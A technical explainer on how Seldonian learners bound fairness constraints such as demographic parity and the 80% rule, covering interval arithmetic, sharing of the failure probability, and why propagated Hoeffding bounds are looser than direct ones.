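Dividing a positive number by a tiny positive number gives a huge positive result, and dividing it by a tiny negative number gives a huge negative one. The possible ratios therefore fall into two separate intervals, one above 2.25 and one below −7.5. *How to Extend Interval Arithmetic* describes division as the only arithmetic operation whose range is sometimes not a single interval.

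Systems differ in how they divide by an interval that contains 0. Many treat the division as undefined. *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis* regards that as unnecessary, because if an interval is a set of numbers, the quotient is the set of all results that exist, and a denominator of exactly 0 contributes none. When the quotient splits into two pieces, Giguere uses the smallest single interval that covers both, which runs from −∞ to ∞. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), which represents an interval by an estimate E and an error ε instead of two endpoints, allows the inverse only if |E| > ε. This condition means that 0 lies outside the interval, so the true denominator is not 0, except with at most the allowed failure probability.

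Under Giguere's rule, the upper end for *g* is infinite, so the learner returns No Solution Found. This result is safe but makes little sense, since the data show that the women's rate is more than twice the men's.

Writing the constraint without a ratio, as `0.8 * (PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])`, avoids the problem. The upper end of its interval is 0.8 × 0.228 − 0.5132 = −0.33, so the model passes. Unlike the ratio, this expression is also defined when the men's true rate is exactly 0.

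### Clipping and empty groups

The software can also clip the interval to the range from 0 to 1, since a rate can't fall outside it. The clipped interval still contains the true rate whenever the original does. The men's interval becomes 0 to 0.228. Clipping alone doesn't fix the ratio, because the interval still includes 0, but the software can add a rule for this case. If *x* is positive and *y* lies between 0 and *d*, then *x*/*y* is at least *a*/*d*. The women's rate is then at least 2.25 times the men's, and the model passes, as long as the men's true rate is not exactly 0.

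Clipping can also change the result when there is no division. If the classifier approves 14% of 1,000 men and 2% of 1,000 women, the women's interval starts at −0.0268 and the men's ends at 0.1868. Giguere's pseudocode adds and subtracts the Hoeffding half-width without clipping, so it would bound the gap at 0.2136, over the limit of 0.2. Clipping the women's interval at 0 lowers the bound to 0.1868, and the model passes. Clipping also works for other quantities with a known range, such as mean squared error, which can't be negative.

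Sometimes a subgroup has no members in the safety data. If the data include no woman in race class 1 who failed to repay, for example, the average for `(FPR | [F,R1])` is 0 divided by 0. A Student's *t* interval is also undefined for a single person, because measuring variation takes at least two values. Software usually represents such a result as "not a number", and this value can be dropped when bounds are combined further up the tree. In Python, for instance, `max(0.1, float('nan'))` returns 0.1, so a constraint on the worst of several groups could pass because one group had no data.

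The Engine guards against this by replacing an undefined lower bound with −∞ and an undefined upper bound with ∞, according to the Seldonian Toolkit. An infinite interval accurately describes a group with no data, and the rules carry it up the tree correctly. The maximum of that group's rate and any other now has an infinite upper end, so the learner returns No Solution Found. The minimum has a finite upper end, because the smaller of two rates can't exceed the one with a finite bound. Infinite ends can create new undefined values higher in the tree, such as 0 × ∞ in a product, and these need the same replacement.

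## How is the allowed failure probability shared among the parts?

The intervals for the bank's two rates have to share δ = 0.05, because the bound on *g* can be wrong if either interval misses its true rate. Software can divide δ in several ways, and some give wider intervals than others.

### The union bound

Suppose the software computes *k* intervals, and interval *j* misses its true value with probability at most δⱼ. The union bound states that

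Pr(at least one interval misses) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + ... + δₖ

To see why, imagine drawing 10,000 sets of safety data. If the men's interval misses on 250 of them and the women's interval misses on 250, then at most 500 sets have a miss. That number is exactly 500 if the two intervals never miss on the same set, and lower if they sometimes do, because adding the counts includes those sets twice. The limit of 500 holds however the misses are related.

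If each of the *k* intervals misses with probability at most δ/*k*, the probability that at least one misses is at most *k* × δ/*k* = δ, so all of them hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Giguere uses this argument to guarantee his bound on *g*. The UMass tutorial on the same method says the intervals must hold simultaneously with probability δ, but it should say 1 − δ.

The union bound only slightly overstates the chance that at least one interval misses when the intervals miss independently, as they do for the bank, where the intervals for men and women use data from different people. If each of the two intervals misses with probability 0.025, that chance is 1 − 0.975² = 0.0494, and the bound is 0.05. The bound is looser when intervals tend to miss on the same data sets. If ten intervals with a share of 0.005 each always missed together, the chance of a miss would be 0.005, a tenth of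 what the user allowed.

### The bank's half-width

The bank's constraint needs both ends of both intervals, and each end can be wrong separately. Four ends share the 0.05, so each gets 0.0125. Hoeffding's inequality for one end then gives

√( ln(1/0.0125) / (2 × 1,000) ) = √( ln 80 / 2,000 ) = 0.0468

Giguere's pseudocode reaches the same number in two steps. It gives each of the *k* base variables δ/*k*, and the 2 inside the logarithm of the two-sided formula then splits that share equally between the two ends of the variable's interval. A one-sided limit on the men's rate minus the women's rate needs only one end of each interval. If each of those ends got the full 0.025, the half-width would be 0.0430.

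The Seldonian Engine stores separate shares of the failure probability for the lower and upper ends of each base variable, and these need not be equal, according to the Seldonian Toolkit. The reference page does not give the default division, but it has little effect on the interval. If the software split a rate's failure probability of 0.025 in the ratio 4 to 1, the ends would lie 0.0442 and 0.0515 from the estimate, compared with 0.0468 for an even split.

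### Halving, merging and equal shares

A simple way to share δ is to start with all of it at the top of the parse tree and halve it at every operation with two inputs. *Variants*, a documentation page for the fair-seldonian project's code, describes this rule and two improvements to it.

Plain halving wastes failure probability on constants. In the 80% rule, `0.8 - min((PR | [M])/(PR | [F]), (PR | [F])/(PR | [M]))`, the outer subtraction gives δ/2 to the constant 0.8, which can't be wrong. The minimum splits the other half between the two ratios, and each division splits its part again, so every rate gets δ/8. The first improvement gives the whole δ to the other input when one is a constant, which raises each rate's share to δ/4.

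Plain halving also treats each appearance of a base variable as a new variable. The 80% rule contains two distinct rates, and each appears twice. The second improvement adds up the shares from all of a variable's appearances and uses the total to compute one interval for that variable. Together, the two improvements give each rate δ/2.

By default, the Engine splits δ equally among the distinct base variables, according to the Seldonian Toolkit, and it stores each variable's bounds to reuse when the variable appears again. Constants get no share of δ. The table shows how each way of splitting δ affects the bank's 80% rule, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The last column assumes that the estimated rates stay at 0.62 and 0.56.

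| Rule | Share per interval | Half-width | Ratio the bank can guarantee | People of each sex needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve at every operation | δ/8 | 0.0537 | 0.752 | about 2,300 |
| Equal share for every appearance | δ/4 | 0.0504 | 0.760 | about 2,000 |
| Equal share for every distinct base variable | δ/2 | 0.0468 | 0.770 | about 1,750 |

Giving each appearance of a rate its own share widens the intervals by 7.6% compared with merging the repeats. This adds no safety, because two intervals for the same rate from the same data have the same center, so if the wider one misses the true rate, the narrower one does too.

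Halving can also produce unequal shares. *Variants* gives the example of a variable A that appears three times, with shares of δ/2, δ/4 and δ/8, which add up to 7δ/8. The expression `A + (A + (A + B))` gives these shares, with the remaining δ/8 going to B. If the user writes the same sum as `B + (A + (A + A))`, B gets δ/2 and A's shares add up to δ/2, so the intervals change even though the constraint means the same thing.

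The page's formula for Hoeffding's interval uses ln(1/δ) for both ends. Each end can miss the true mean with probability up to δ, so the interval can miss it with probability up to 2δ. The project uses this formula in the candidate search, where a mistake can't make the learner unsafe, but a safety test needs ln(2/δ).

Users of the Engine can also set the shares by hand, with one number for each distinct base variable. If the numbers don't add up to δ, the Engine rescales them so that they do. At δ = 0.05, shares of 0.04 and 0.04 become 0.025 and 0.025, and so do shares of 0.01 and 0.01.

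### The best split for a linear expression

Manual shares are useful only if some split is clearly better than an equal one. For an expression that adds and subtracts base variables with fixed coefficients, we can work out the best split. Let cⱼ be the coefficient of base variable *j*, Rⱼ the width of the range its values can take, and nⱼ its number of cases. With a two-sided Hoeffding interval for each variable, the half-width of the whole expression is the sum of the terms

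wⱼ √( ln(2/δⱼ) ), where wⱼ = |cⱼ| Rⱼ / √(2nⱼ)

The shares δⱼ must add up to δ. Giving variable *j* slightly more failure probability shrinks its term at the rate

wⱼ / ( 2 δⱼ √( ln(2/δⱼ) ) )

The total width is smallest when a small increase in any variable's failure probability δⱼ would reduce the total by the same amount. Otherwise, moving a little failure probability from a variable where it reduces the total less to one where it reduces the total more would shrink the total further. So δⱼ must be proportional to wⱼ / √(ln(2/δⱼ)). The square root changes slowly, from 2.45 at δⱼ = 0.005 to 1.98 at δⱼ = 0.04, so the best shares are roughly proportional to wⱼ, which is coefficient × range / √n.

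Suppose the bank wants to bound the difference between men's and women's positive rates, and its safety data contain 1,800 men and 200 women. Both coefficients have size 1 and both ranges are 1, so only the group sizes affect the split. The women's weight is √(1,800/200) = 3 times the men's, which suggests giving the women a failure probability of 0.0375 and the men 0.0125.

| Split of δ = 0.05 | Men's half-width | Women's half-width | Total |
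|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.0349 | 0.1047 | 0.1396 |
| 3 to 1 in favor of the women | 0.0375 | 0.0997 | 0.1373 |

The total falls by less than 2%. The exact optimum gives the women about 77% of δ and a total of 0.1372. Adding 70 people in the same proportions would reduce the total by about as much. Adding 100 women and keeping equal shares would reduce it to 0.120.

A large coefficient has a similar effect. The sum `A + (A + (A + B))` is 3A + B, so its best split is close to 3 to 1 in favor of A. With 1,000 cases for each variable and values between 0 and 1, this split gives a half-width of 0.1841. Equal shares give 0.1872, and merged halving, with its 7 to 1 split, gives 0.1849. Without merging the three copies of A, the half-width is 0.2046, so counting A three times widens the interval far more than choosing a poor split does.

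Equal shares can never be very far from the best split, because no variable can get more than the whole δ. For two base variables at δ = 0.05, equal shares make each interval 9% wider than it would be with all of δ, so no other split can save more than that. For ten variables, the limit is 27%. A split can come close to these limits only if one variable contributes almost all of the width.

The derivation is almost the same for Student's *t* intervals, with the standard deviation in place of the range. But the bank has to estimate the standard deviation from data, and it matters which data it uses.

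### Fixing the shares in advance

The union bound applies to intervals whose shares don't depend on the safety data. If the software uses the safety data to pick the split that gives the lowest bound, it is in effect running many tests and reporting the best result.

The constraint `min(A, B) <= 0.1` requires at least one of two error rates to be at most 0.1. Suppose δ = 0.05 and both true rates are slightly above 0.1, so the model breaks the constraint. Suppose also that the two estimates come from separate groups of people. If each rate gets half of δ, the chance that the model passes is at most 0.05. If the software instead checks which estimate is lower and gives that rate all of δ, the model passes whenever either rate would have passed with the whole δ. The chance of this can be as high as 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

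The UMass tutorial allows the learner to choose its candidate in any way that doesn't use the safety data, and the shares can be chosen under the same condition. The bank can use the candidate data to estimate standard deviations, try out different splits and fix the one that looks best. It can also use the number of men and women in the safety data, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any given group sizes. The 3 to 1 split above requires only those two numbers. The bank must not use the classifier's decisions for the people in the safety data.

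Trying new shares after the learner returns No Solution Found also amounts to choosing them from the safety data. According to UMass, the learner needs entirely new safety data for its next attempt. This applies even if the user has changed only the weights.

### What more base variables cost

Going from two base variables to ten cuts each variable's share of the failure probability from 0.025 to 0.005 but widens its confidence interval by only 17%. For a rate estimated from 1,000 people, the half-width grows from 0.0468 to 0.0547.

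The reason is that the probability of a large error falls very quickly as the error grows. According to Hoeffding's inequality, the sample mean of *n* values between 0 and 1 is off by more than ε with probability at most

2 exp(−2nε²)

A slightly wider interval therefore misses much less often. The half-width depends on the share through the square root of a logarithm. Dividing the share by 5 adds ln 5 = 1.61 to a logarithm of 4.38, a 37% increase, which widens the interval by only 17% after taking the square root. Going from two variables to a hundred would widen each interval by 38%.

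Student's *t* intervals widen by a somewhat larger percentage. Going from two variables to ten increases their half-width by about 25%, from 0.034 to 0.043 for the bank's men, but they remain narrower than Hoeffding's.

These figures include only the effect of sharing δ. When an expression adds ten base variables, their half-widths also add, which usually has a much larger effect.

### Several constraints

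A user who wants to forbid several behaviors can write a separate constraint string for each, with its own δᵢ. Hoag and colleagues set no limit on the number of strings. The Engine builds one parse tree per string and shares each δᵢ only among the base variables in that tree. The Seldonian Toolkit's reference page *seldonian.parse_tree.parse_tree.make_parse_trees_from_constraints* describes a function that builds the trees for a list of strings. The function takes one δ per string but has no argument for manual weights, so a user who wants them has to build that tree separately.

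By the union bound, all the constraints hold with probability at least 1 − Σδᵢ, where δᵢ is the allowed failure probability of constraint i. With ten constraints at δ = 0.05 each, the guarantee is only 50%. If the user wants 95% for the whole set, the obvious choice is δ = 0.005 for each constraint.

A learner with a safety test has a stronger guarantee than this because it returns a candidate only if every upper bound is at most 0. Suppose the candidate breaks the third constraint. The learner can return it only if it passes the test for that constraint, which happens with probability at most δ₃, however many other constraints there are. The chance of returning a model that breaks at least one constraint is therefore at most the largest δᵢ. With ten constraints at 0.05 each, the learner still has at least a 95% chance of not returning a model that breaks any of them.

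The sum of the failure probabilities matters to a user who reads the individual bounds. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C* trains a linear model on simulated data and requires its mean squared error to be at most 2.0 and at least 1.25, each with δ = 0.1. (The lower limit is contrived, to create a conflict with the learner's objective.) The learner returns a model, and the upper bounds on the two constraint functions are about −0.271 and −0.245. Adding the limits back puts the error between 1.49 and 1.73. Both ends have to be right, so the confidence in this range is only 80%. But the chance that the learner returns a model with an error outside the limits of 1.25 and 2.0 is at most 10%, as far as the Student's *t* approximation holds.

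Splitting one string into several can therefore narrow the intervals. The single string that uses `max` to limit both gaps in equalized odds to 0.2 needs eight interval ends, so each end gets 0.00625 at δ = 0.05. Two separate strings, each with δ = 0.05, need four ends apiece, so each end gets 0.0125 and the intervals are about 7% narrower. The safety test keeps the total failure probability at 0.05, not 0.10.

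The same method works for an absolute value. The bank can replace `abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.2` with two strings, one for each direction of the difference, and keep δ = 0.05 for each. Each string uses only one end of each rate's confidence interval, so software that gives the whole share to that end can use 0.025 per end instead of 0.0125. The upper bound on the gap falls from 0.1536 to 0.1459. At the estimated rates, the bank would then pass with about 380 people of each sex instead of 450.

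## How loose is the propagated bound, and why?

With 1,000 men and 1,000 women in its safety data, the bank can guarantee that the gap between their positive rates is at most 0.1536. The estimated gap is 0.06, so the margin is 0.0936, the sum of the half-widths of the two rates' confidence intervals. If the bank bounds the difference as a single statistic, the same data and δ give a margin of only 0.0607.

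Part of the excess comes from sharing δ, which makes each rate's interval wider than it would be alone. More comes from requiring the propagated bound to hold everywhere in the box formed by these intervals, including the corner where every base variable is at its worst end at once. The bound can be looser still when a variable appears more than once in an expression, because interval arithmetic lets each appearance take a different value. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem.

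### A direct bound on the difference

The usual formula for Hoeffding's inequality covers an average of values that all have the same range. The general form covers any sum of independent values. If value *i* has a range of width rᵢ, the sum is further than *t* from its expected value with probability at most

2 exp( −2t² / Σrᵢ² )

The difference between the two positive rates is such a sum. Each approved man adds 1/1,000 to it, each approved woman subtracts 1/1,000, and everyone else contributes 0. That makes 2,000 independent values with ranges of 1/1,000, and the squares of the ranges add up to 0.002. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for *t* gives

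t = √( 0.001 × ln 40 ) = 0.0607

The true difference is therefore between −0.0007 and 0.1207 with 95% confidence, and its absolute value is at most 0.1207. At the estimated rates, the bank's model would need about 190 people of each sex, instead of 450, to meet the limit of 0.2.

The looser bound can also change whether a model passes. The bank's model failed the 80% rule because the propagated upper bound on *g* was 0.0304, which is above 0. Rewritten without the ratio, the rule requires 0.8 times the men's rate minus the women's rate to be at most 0, and the same with the sexes swapped. The first expression is estimated at −0.064, and a direct bound adds a margin of 0.055, which leaves it below 0. The swapped expression is further below, so the model would pass with the data the bank already has. Passing would take about 1,750 people of each sex with propagated intervals, compared with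 about 740 with the direct bound.

This approach only works when the requirement can be written as a sum of independent values. The men and women must also be separate people, which the propagated bound doesn't require.

The similar idea of pairing each man with a woman, as Thomas and colleagues did in their regression algorithm, tightens the bound much less when combined with Hoeffding's inequality. The difference within a pair lies between −1 and 1, so its range is 2, and 1,000 pairs give a half-width of 0.0859. Hoeffding's inequality uses only this range and ignores that the difference has two independent parts. Student's *t* uses the actual spread of the differences and gives a half-width of 0.043 with or without pairing.

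### What sharing δ costs, and what the box costs

The propagated margin is 0.0936/0.0607 = 1.54 times the direct one. This ratio is the product of two factors:

- Sharing δ costs a factor of √(ln 80 / ln 40) = 1.09. The propagated bound gives each of four interval ends 0.0125, and the direct bound gives each of its two ends 0.025.
- The box costs a factor of √2 = 1.41. The propagated bound adds the two half-widths. For independent errors of equal size, the combined error is only √2 times as large as each one, not twice as large.

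Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a factor of 1.54 costs about 2.4 times the data.

The box consists of every pair of rates within the two intervals. For the true rates to be at its worst corner, where the men's rate is 0.6668 and the women's is 0.5132, the men's estimate must be too low by 0.0468 and the women's too high by the same amount. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error of at least that size in a given direction has a probability of at most 1 in 80. The two samples are independent, so the probability of both errors is at most 1 in 6,400.

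The direct formula gives the same figure for the whole difference. The probability that the estimated difference is too low by more than 0.0936 is at most 1 in 6,400, and the same holds for too high. The bank accepted a 5% chance that its interval would be wrong, but the interval it got is wrong at most 0.03% of the time. That extra confidence, which the bank hadn't asked for, required more data.

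The loss grows with the number of base variables. The table is for an expression that adds or subtracts *k* rates, each measured on a separate group of equal size, with two-sided intervals and δ = 0.05.

| Base variables | Factor from sharing δ | Factor from the box | Total | Times as much data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.41 | 1.54 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 2.00 | 2.35 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.27 | 3.16 | 4.03 | 16 |

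The box loosens the bound less when one group contributes most of the error. With 1,800 men and 200 women, the women's half-width is three times the men's, and the factor from the box falls from 1.41 to 1.26. The factor is at most √*k*, which it reaches when all the half-widths are equal.

Taking the maximum or minimum of separate rates doesn't loosen the bound in this way, because the errors don't add up. For example, Thomas and colleagues list a fairness definition called representation disparity, which is the largest loss in any group. Its propagated upper bound is the largest of the groups' upper bounds. With more groups, each gets a smaller share of δ, but their half-widths are still not added together. A limit on the worst group's error rate therefore takes less data to check than a limit on the difference between two groups' rates.

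The propagated bound stays loose even with better intervals at the leaves. With Student's *t* intervals, the bank's propagated margin is 0.070, while a *t* interval for the difference has a margin of 0.043. The ratio is 1.62, slightly worse than with Hoeffding's inequality. The box still contributes a factor of √2, but the factor from sharing δ rises from 1.09 to 1.14.

### Variables that appear more than once

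Suppose the bank wants to limit how far the women's rate falls short of the men's, as a fraction of the men's rate. With A for the men's rate and B for the women's, the shortfall is (A − B)/A, which is the same number as 1 − B/A. For the first form, the tree gives these intervals:

```
divide                  [-0.0586, 0.2680]
├── subtract            [-0.0336, 0.1536]
│   ├── (PR | [M])      [ 0.5732, 0.6668]
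│   └── (PR | [F])      [ 0.5132, 0.6068]
└── (PR | [M])          [ 0.5732, 0.6668]
```

The second form has a lower upper end:

```
subtract                [-0.0586, 0.2304]
├── 1                   [ 1.0000, 1.0000]
└── divide              [ 0.7696, 1.0586]
    ├── (PR | [F])      [ 0.5132, 0.6068]
    └── (PR | [M])      [ 0.5732, 0.6668]
```

The shortfall could reach 0.268 only if the men's rate were 0.6668 in the numerator and 0.5732 in the denominator, which is impossible because the same rate appears in both places. The largest shortfall anywhere in the box is 0.1536/0.6668 = 0.230, the value the second form gives.

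If the bank's limit were 0.25, the model would fail the constraint in the first form and pass it in the second, with the same data and leaf intervals. At the estimated rates, passing in the first form takes about 65% more data. When the Engine shares δ, it merges the two appearances of the men's rate and gives them one interval instead of two, but the arithmetic still uses that interval twice.

Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, is another example. Thomas and colleagues' list includes a definition that compares it between groups. Let *x* be the share of all cases that are true positives and *y* the share that are false positives, so precision is x/(x + y). If *x* is between 0.3 and 0.4 and *y* is between 0.1 and 0.2, interval arithmetic gives a precision between 0.5 and 1. Rewriting the expression as 1/(1 + y/x) gives the exact range, 0.6 to 0.8.

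Software can miss a repeated quantity if it appears under two names. Hoag and colleagues list Toolkit measure functions for both the positive rate and the negative rate. For any group, the two rates add up to exactly 1, but software that treats them as separate base variables would bound their sum for the bank's men at 1 plus or minus 0.0936.

### When the arithmetic itself loses nothing

If each variable appears only once and no denominator's interval contains 0, the interval at the root is exactly the range of *g* over the box. The two branches below any node share no variables, so any value from one can occur with any value from the other. Each rule of interval arithmetic gives the exact range of its operation over all such pairs, so no step up the tree loosens the bound.

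Demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality each use two rates, and equalized odds uses four. Each rate appears only once in the expression, so rewriting the expression cannot tighten the bound for a given box. All of the looseness comes from the intervals at the leaves and from combining them into a box.

Disparate impact uses each positive rate twice, in min(A/B, B/A), but this doesn't loosen the upper bound on *g* that the safety test needs. That bound depends on the lower end of the minimum. Each ratio contains each rate only once, so its lower end is exact and occurs at a corner of the box. The smallest value of the minimum over the box is the smaller of those two lower ends, which is what the rule returns.

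The same reasoning applies to the lower end of any minimum and the upper end of any maximum, however many variables the branches share. Suppose a bank compares three groups, and the intervals for their positive rates all run from 0.5 to 0.6. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.1 on the largest of the three pairwise gaps, which is exact even though each rate appears in two gaps. For the sum of the gaps, it gives 0.3, but the sum is always twice the distance between the highest and lowest rates, so it can't exceed 0.2.

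### Giguere's validity experiment

Giguere tested whether propagated bounds hold as often as they should. He used 5,278 records that ProPublica had collected to study COMPAS, a system that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Each record includes a person's features, race and whether they reoffended. He treated these records as the entire population, so he could compute the true value of *g*.

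He trained one logistic regression model on all the records to predict reoffending. He then drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 records each, with replacement. From each sample, he computed upper bounds on *g* at δ = 0.05 for the five fairness definitions, using Hoeffding's inequality and Student's *t* separately. The limit was 0.8 for disparate impact and 0.1 for each of the others. For equalized odds, the 0.1 limit applied to the sum of two gaps.

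In every case, at least 95% of the bounds were above the true value of *g*. The *t* intervals always gave tighter bounds than Hoeffding's inequality, but both gave loose bounds for equalized odds. Giguere plots the distribution of the bounds but doesn't report average widths or exact failure counts.

The looseness makes this an easy test to pass. In the bank's example, a propagated bound with *t* intervals would fall below the true gap in only about 1 of 1,300 samples, so a run of 1,000 samples would show about one failure, while the test allows 50. The *t* intervals at the leaves could miss somewhat more often than they should and the test would still pass. The experiment is good evidence that the bounds on *g* hold but weak evidence that the leaf intervals are accurate.

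For demographic parity, 1,000 records split evenly between the two groups give a Hoeffding margin of 0.132, and any other split makes it larger. The limit on the gap was 0.1, so the upper bound on *g* was above 0 in every sample, even one with no measured gap. The same is true of the other three definitions that limit gaps. These bounds are valid, but a learner using them would always have returned No Solution Found.

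Equalized odds has the loosest bound because it combines every source of looseness except the dependency problem. Its four rates come from four separate parts of the sample, split by race and by whether the person reoffended. If each part has 250 records, each Hoeffding half-width is 0.101, and the four add up to a margin of 0.403. With *t* intervals and error rates near 0.3, the margin falls to about 0.29.

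The sum of two absolute gaps is the largest of the four sums formed by giving each gap a plus or minus sign. A direct bound can therefore handle the absolute values by bounding all four sums, with a quarter of δ allotted to each, which gives a margin of 0.187. The propagated margin is 2.15 times as wide, so it needs 4.6 times as much data to match the direct one.

### Does dependence between the estimates explain it?

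Giguere gives two reasons why the bound is loose. First, Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, and the better results with *t* intervals support this explanation. Second, in his view, interval arithmetic assumes the base variables are independent, which makes the bound too loose when they are correlated.

The propagated bound does not assume that the estimates are independent, and this generality makes it loose. A method that assumed independence could use the direct formula and get a tighter result. Giguere's account also predicts that the looseness should disappear when the estimates are independent. But the bound is still loose in his own experiment, where the rates in each constraint come from separate groups of people and are therefore independent once the group sizes are known.

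His first example is wrong as printed. He takes two parameters between 0 and 1, says that one equals minus the other, and concludes that their difference is 0 and that interval arithmetic can only show it is at most 2. Two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, and if one is minus the other, their difference is twice the first. A later example is correct. E[f] + E[−f] is always 0, but software that treats the two terms as unrelated variables returns an interval of positive width.

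That example shows that his explanation is partly right, because when two base variables constrain each other, the box contains combinations that can't occur. How much this loosens the bound depends on the expression, as the bank's data show. The calculation in the third row assumes that exactly half of all applicants are women, so the women's rate minus the overall rate is half the gap between women and men.

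| Expression | Relation between the two estimates | Propagated margin | Direct margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's positive rate minus men's negative rate | Errors are equal and opposite | 0.0936 | 0.0859 | 1.09 |
| Men's positive rate minus women's positive rate | Independent | 0.0936 | 0.0607 | 1.54 |
| Women's positive rate minus everyone's positive rate | Share the same 1,000 women | 0.0799 | 0.0304 | 2.63 |
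| Men's positive rate plus men's negative rate | Errors are equal and opposite | 0.0936 | 0 | No limit |

In the first row, an error that makes the men's positive rate too high makes their negative rate too low by the same amount. The errors therefore add up in the difference, the worst corner of the box can occur, and the only loss comes from sharing δ. In the third row, unusually creditworthy women in the sample push both estimates up, and much of the error cancels in the difference. The propagated bound ignores this cancellation, so it needs about 6.9 times the data. Dependence can therefore make the loss either smaller or larger than it is for independent estimates.

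### How much data the learners needed for student grades

In their experiment with Brazilian students, Thomas and colleagues used propagated bounds for classifiers under five definitions of fairness. They ran 250 trials for each training set size. In each trial, they drew a training set at random, ran the algorithms on it, and tested the resulting classifiers on a larger set of other students.

Thomas and colleagues report that the Seldonian algorithms returned models "using a reasonable amount of data" for all five definitions. They acknowledge in the supplement that accuracy and the share of runs that returned a model were low in some cases. Two other fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, always returned a classifier, but it was often unfair when the training set was small. Thomas and colleagues show the share of runs that returned a model as curves on a logarithmic scale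 and don't state how many students each definition required.

The Seldonian Toolkit repeated the experiment in *Tutorial E*, with 50 trials per sample size and only the Student's *t* version. The Seldonian learner again needed more data than any other method before it returned a model, and it was the only one that always satisfied the constraints. It needed slightly fewer students than in 2019 to reach its best accuracy and to return a model every time. The tutorial attributes the improvement to its candidate search, which used gradient descent on a logistic regression model instead of the 2019 version's black-box search over linear classifiers.

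For demographic parity, a second possible reason is the limit on the gap, which is 0.2 in the tutorial but 0.15 in the supplement to the 2019 paper. For a model with no measured gap, the stricter limit requires about 1.8 times as much safety data. The limits for the other four definitions are the same in both.

The table shows approximately how many students the bound alone would require in the safety data for a model to pass in an experiment like this, using Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 and the limits from 2019. It assumes that half of the students are men, that half of each sex earn high grades, that the model gives a positive prediction to half of each sex, and that the sample shows no difference between the sexes. The direct bound for disparate impact uses the form without ratios.

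| Definition | Limit | Students needed, propagated bound | Students needed, direct bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Gap of 0.15 | 780 | 330 |
| Equal opportunity | Gap of 0.2 | 880 | 370 |
| Predictive equality | Gap of 0.2 | 880 | 370 |
| Equalized odds | Sum of gaps of 0.35 | 1,330 | 290 |
| Disparate impact | Ratio of 0.8 | 1,420 | 600 |

Equalized odds needs 70% more data than demographic parity when both use the propagated bound, but less when both use the direct bound. So if one definition needs more students than another in an experiment, the reason may be how the software computes the bound rather than how strict the definition is.

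The published runs can't separate these effects because they compare definitions that differ in their limits, in the number of base variables, in how many students count toward each rate, and in how hard it is to find an accurate model that satisfies them. Measuring how much propagation loosens the bound would require testing the same candidate models on the same safety data with both kinds of bound, which neither experiment did.

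The learners' failure rates of under 5% don't measure the looseness either. The search looks for candidates that will pass, so a low failure rate could come from either good candidates or a loose bound.

Hoag and colleagues test a constraint that compares a house-price model's accuracy in two zip codes. On simulated prices, their learner began to return models at about 1,000 data points, and these models never violated the constraint. Ordinary linear regression always violated it. The constraint has two base variables, but again there is no direct bound for comparison.

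In Thomas and colleagues' simulation with job applicants, the learner needed about 30 times as much data with Hoeffding's inequality as with Student's *t*. Both versions used paired differences without propagation, so the whole gap comes from the choice of inequality. That choice mattered far more there than the factor of 2.4 due to propagation for a difference between two rates.

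## What makes the bound tighter?

The bank's classifier failed the 80% rule because propagated Hoeffding intervals could guarantee a ratio of only 0.770. The bank can raise that figure by using narrower intervals for the two rates, or by bounding a larger part of the expression as a single statistic. Most of these methods need algebra specific to the constraint, and the one that raises the figure most loses the finite-sample guarantee.

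### Rewriting a ratio as linear inequalities

Let F and M be the positive rates of women and men. If both are above 0, the 80% rule holds exactly when

F − 0.8M ≥ 0 and M − 0.8F ≥ 0

A direct bound treats each expression as one sum, as it did for the difference between the rates. In the first, every approved woman adds 1/1,000 and every approved man subtracts 0.8/1,000, so the squares of the ranges add up to 1,000 × (1 + 0.64)/1,000² = 0.00164. With δ/2 = 0.025 for each expression, the margin is

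√( 0.00164 × ln(1/0.025) / 2 ) = 0.055

The first expression is estimated at 0.064, so its lower bound is 0.009. The second is further above 0, and the model passes.

Rewriting the ratio as a linear expression doesn't tighten the bound by itself. If the software propagated the same two intervals through F − 0.8M, the lowest possible value would be 0.5132 − 0.8 × 0.6668 = −0.020, and the model would still fail. The bound gets tighter because the linear expression can be bounded as one sum, which isn't possible with a ratio.

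The learner returns a model only if both inequalities pass, so each can use the full δ of 0.05. The bank then needs about 600 people of each sex instead of about 740.

The method also gives a lower bound on the ratio itself. The bank can raise the limit from 0.8 until the first inequality no longer passes, which happens at 0.814.

Constraints on some other ratios can be rewritten as constraints on a single average. The F1 score, a common measure of a classifier's quality, equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the shares of all cases that are true positives, false positives and false negatives. Requiring a score of at least 0.8 is the same as requiring 0.4TP − 0.8(FP + FN) to be at least 0. Each true positive contributes 0.4 to this average, and each error contributes −0.8. But a limit on the gap between two groups' precision doesn't simplify this way, because clearing the denominators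 leaves products of averages. Someone has to know which constraints can be rewritten and do the algebra correctly.

### Pairing cases

The Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.MEDCustomBaseNode* pairs men with women, as Thomas and colleagues did for their regression constraint. The difference in mean error between the sexes is then a single leaf of the parse tree with one interval, instead of two leaves with an interval each.

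For the bank's positive rates, pairing gives a tighter Hoeffding bound than propagation only if the smaller group is at least about 70% as large as the larger one. With 1,000 pairs, the half-width is 0.086 instead of 0.094. With 1,800 men and 200 women, it is 0.192, compared with 0.140 for propagation and 0.101 for a direct bound on the difference.

With Student's *t*, the bank could avoid this loss by matching each woman with nine men and averaging the men's outcomes. At the estimated rates of 0.62 and 0.56, one-to-one pairs give a half-width of 0.097 and groups of ten give 0.073. An ordinary *t* interval for two separate samples also gives 0.073. The Engine's node makes only one-to-one pairs.

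Pairing works much better when both measurements come from the same case. UMass describes a constraint that a new model must not cause undesirable outcomes more often than the current one. For each case, the software labels each model's output 1 if it is undesirable and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the current model's label from the new model's.

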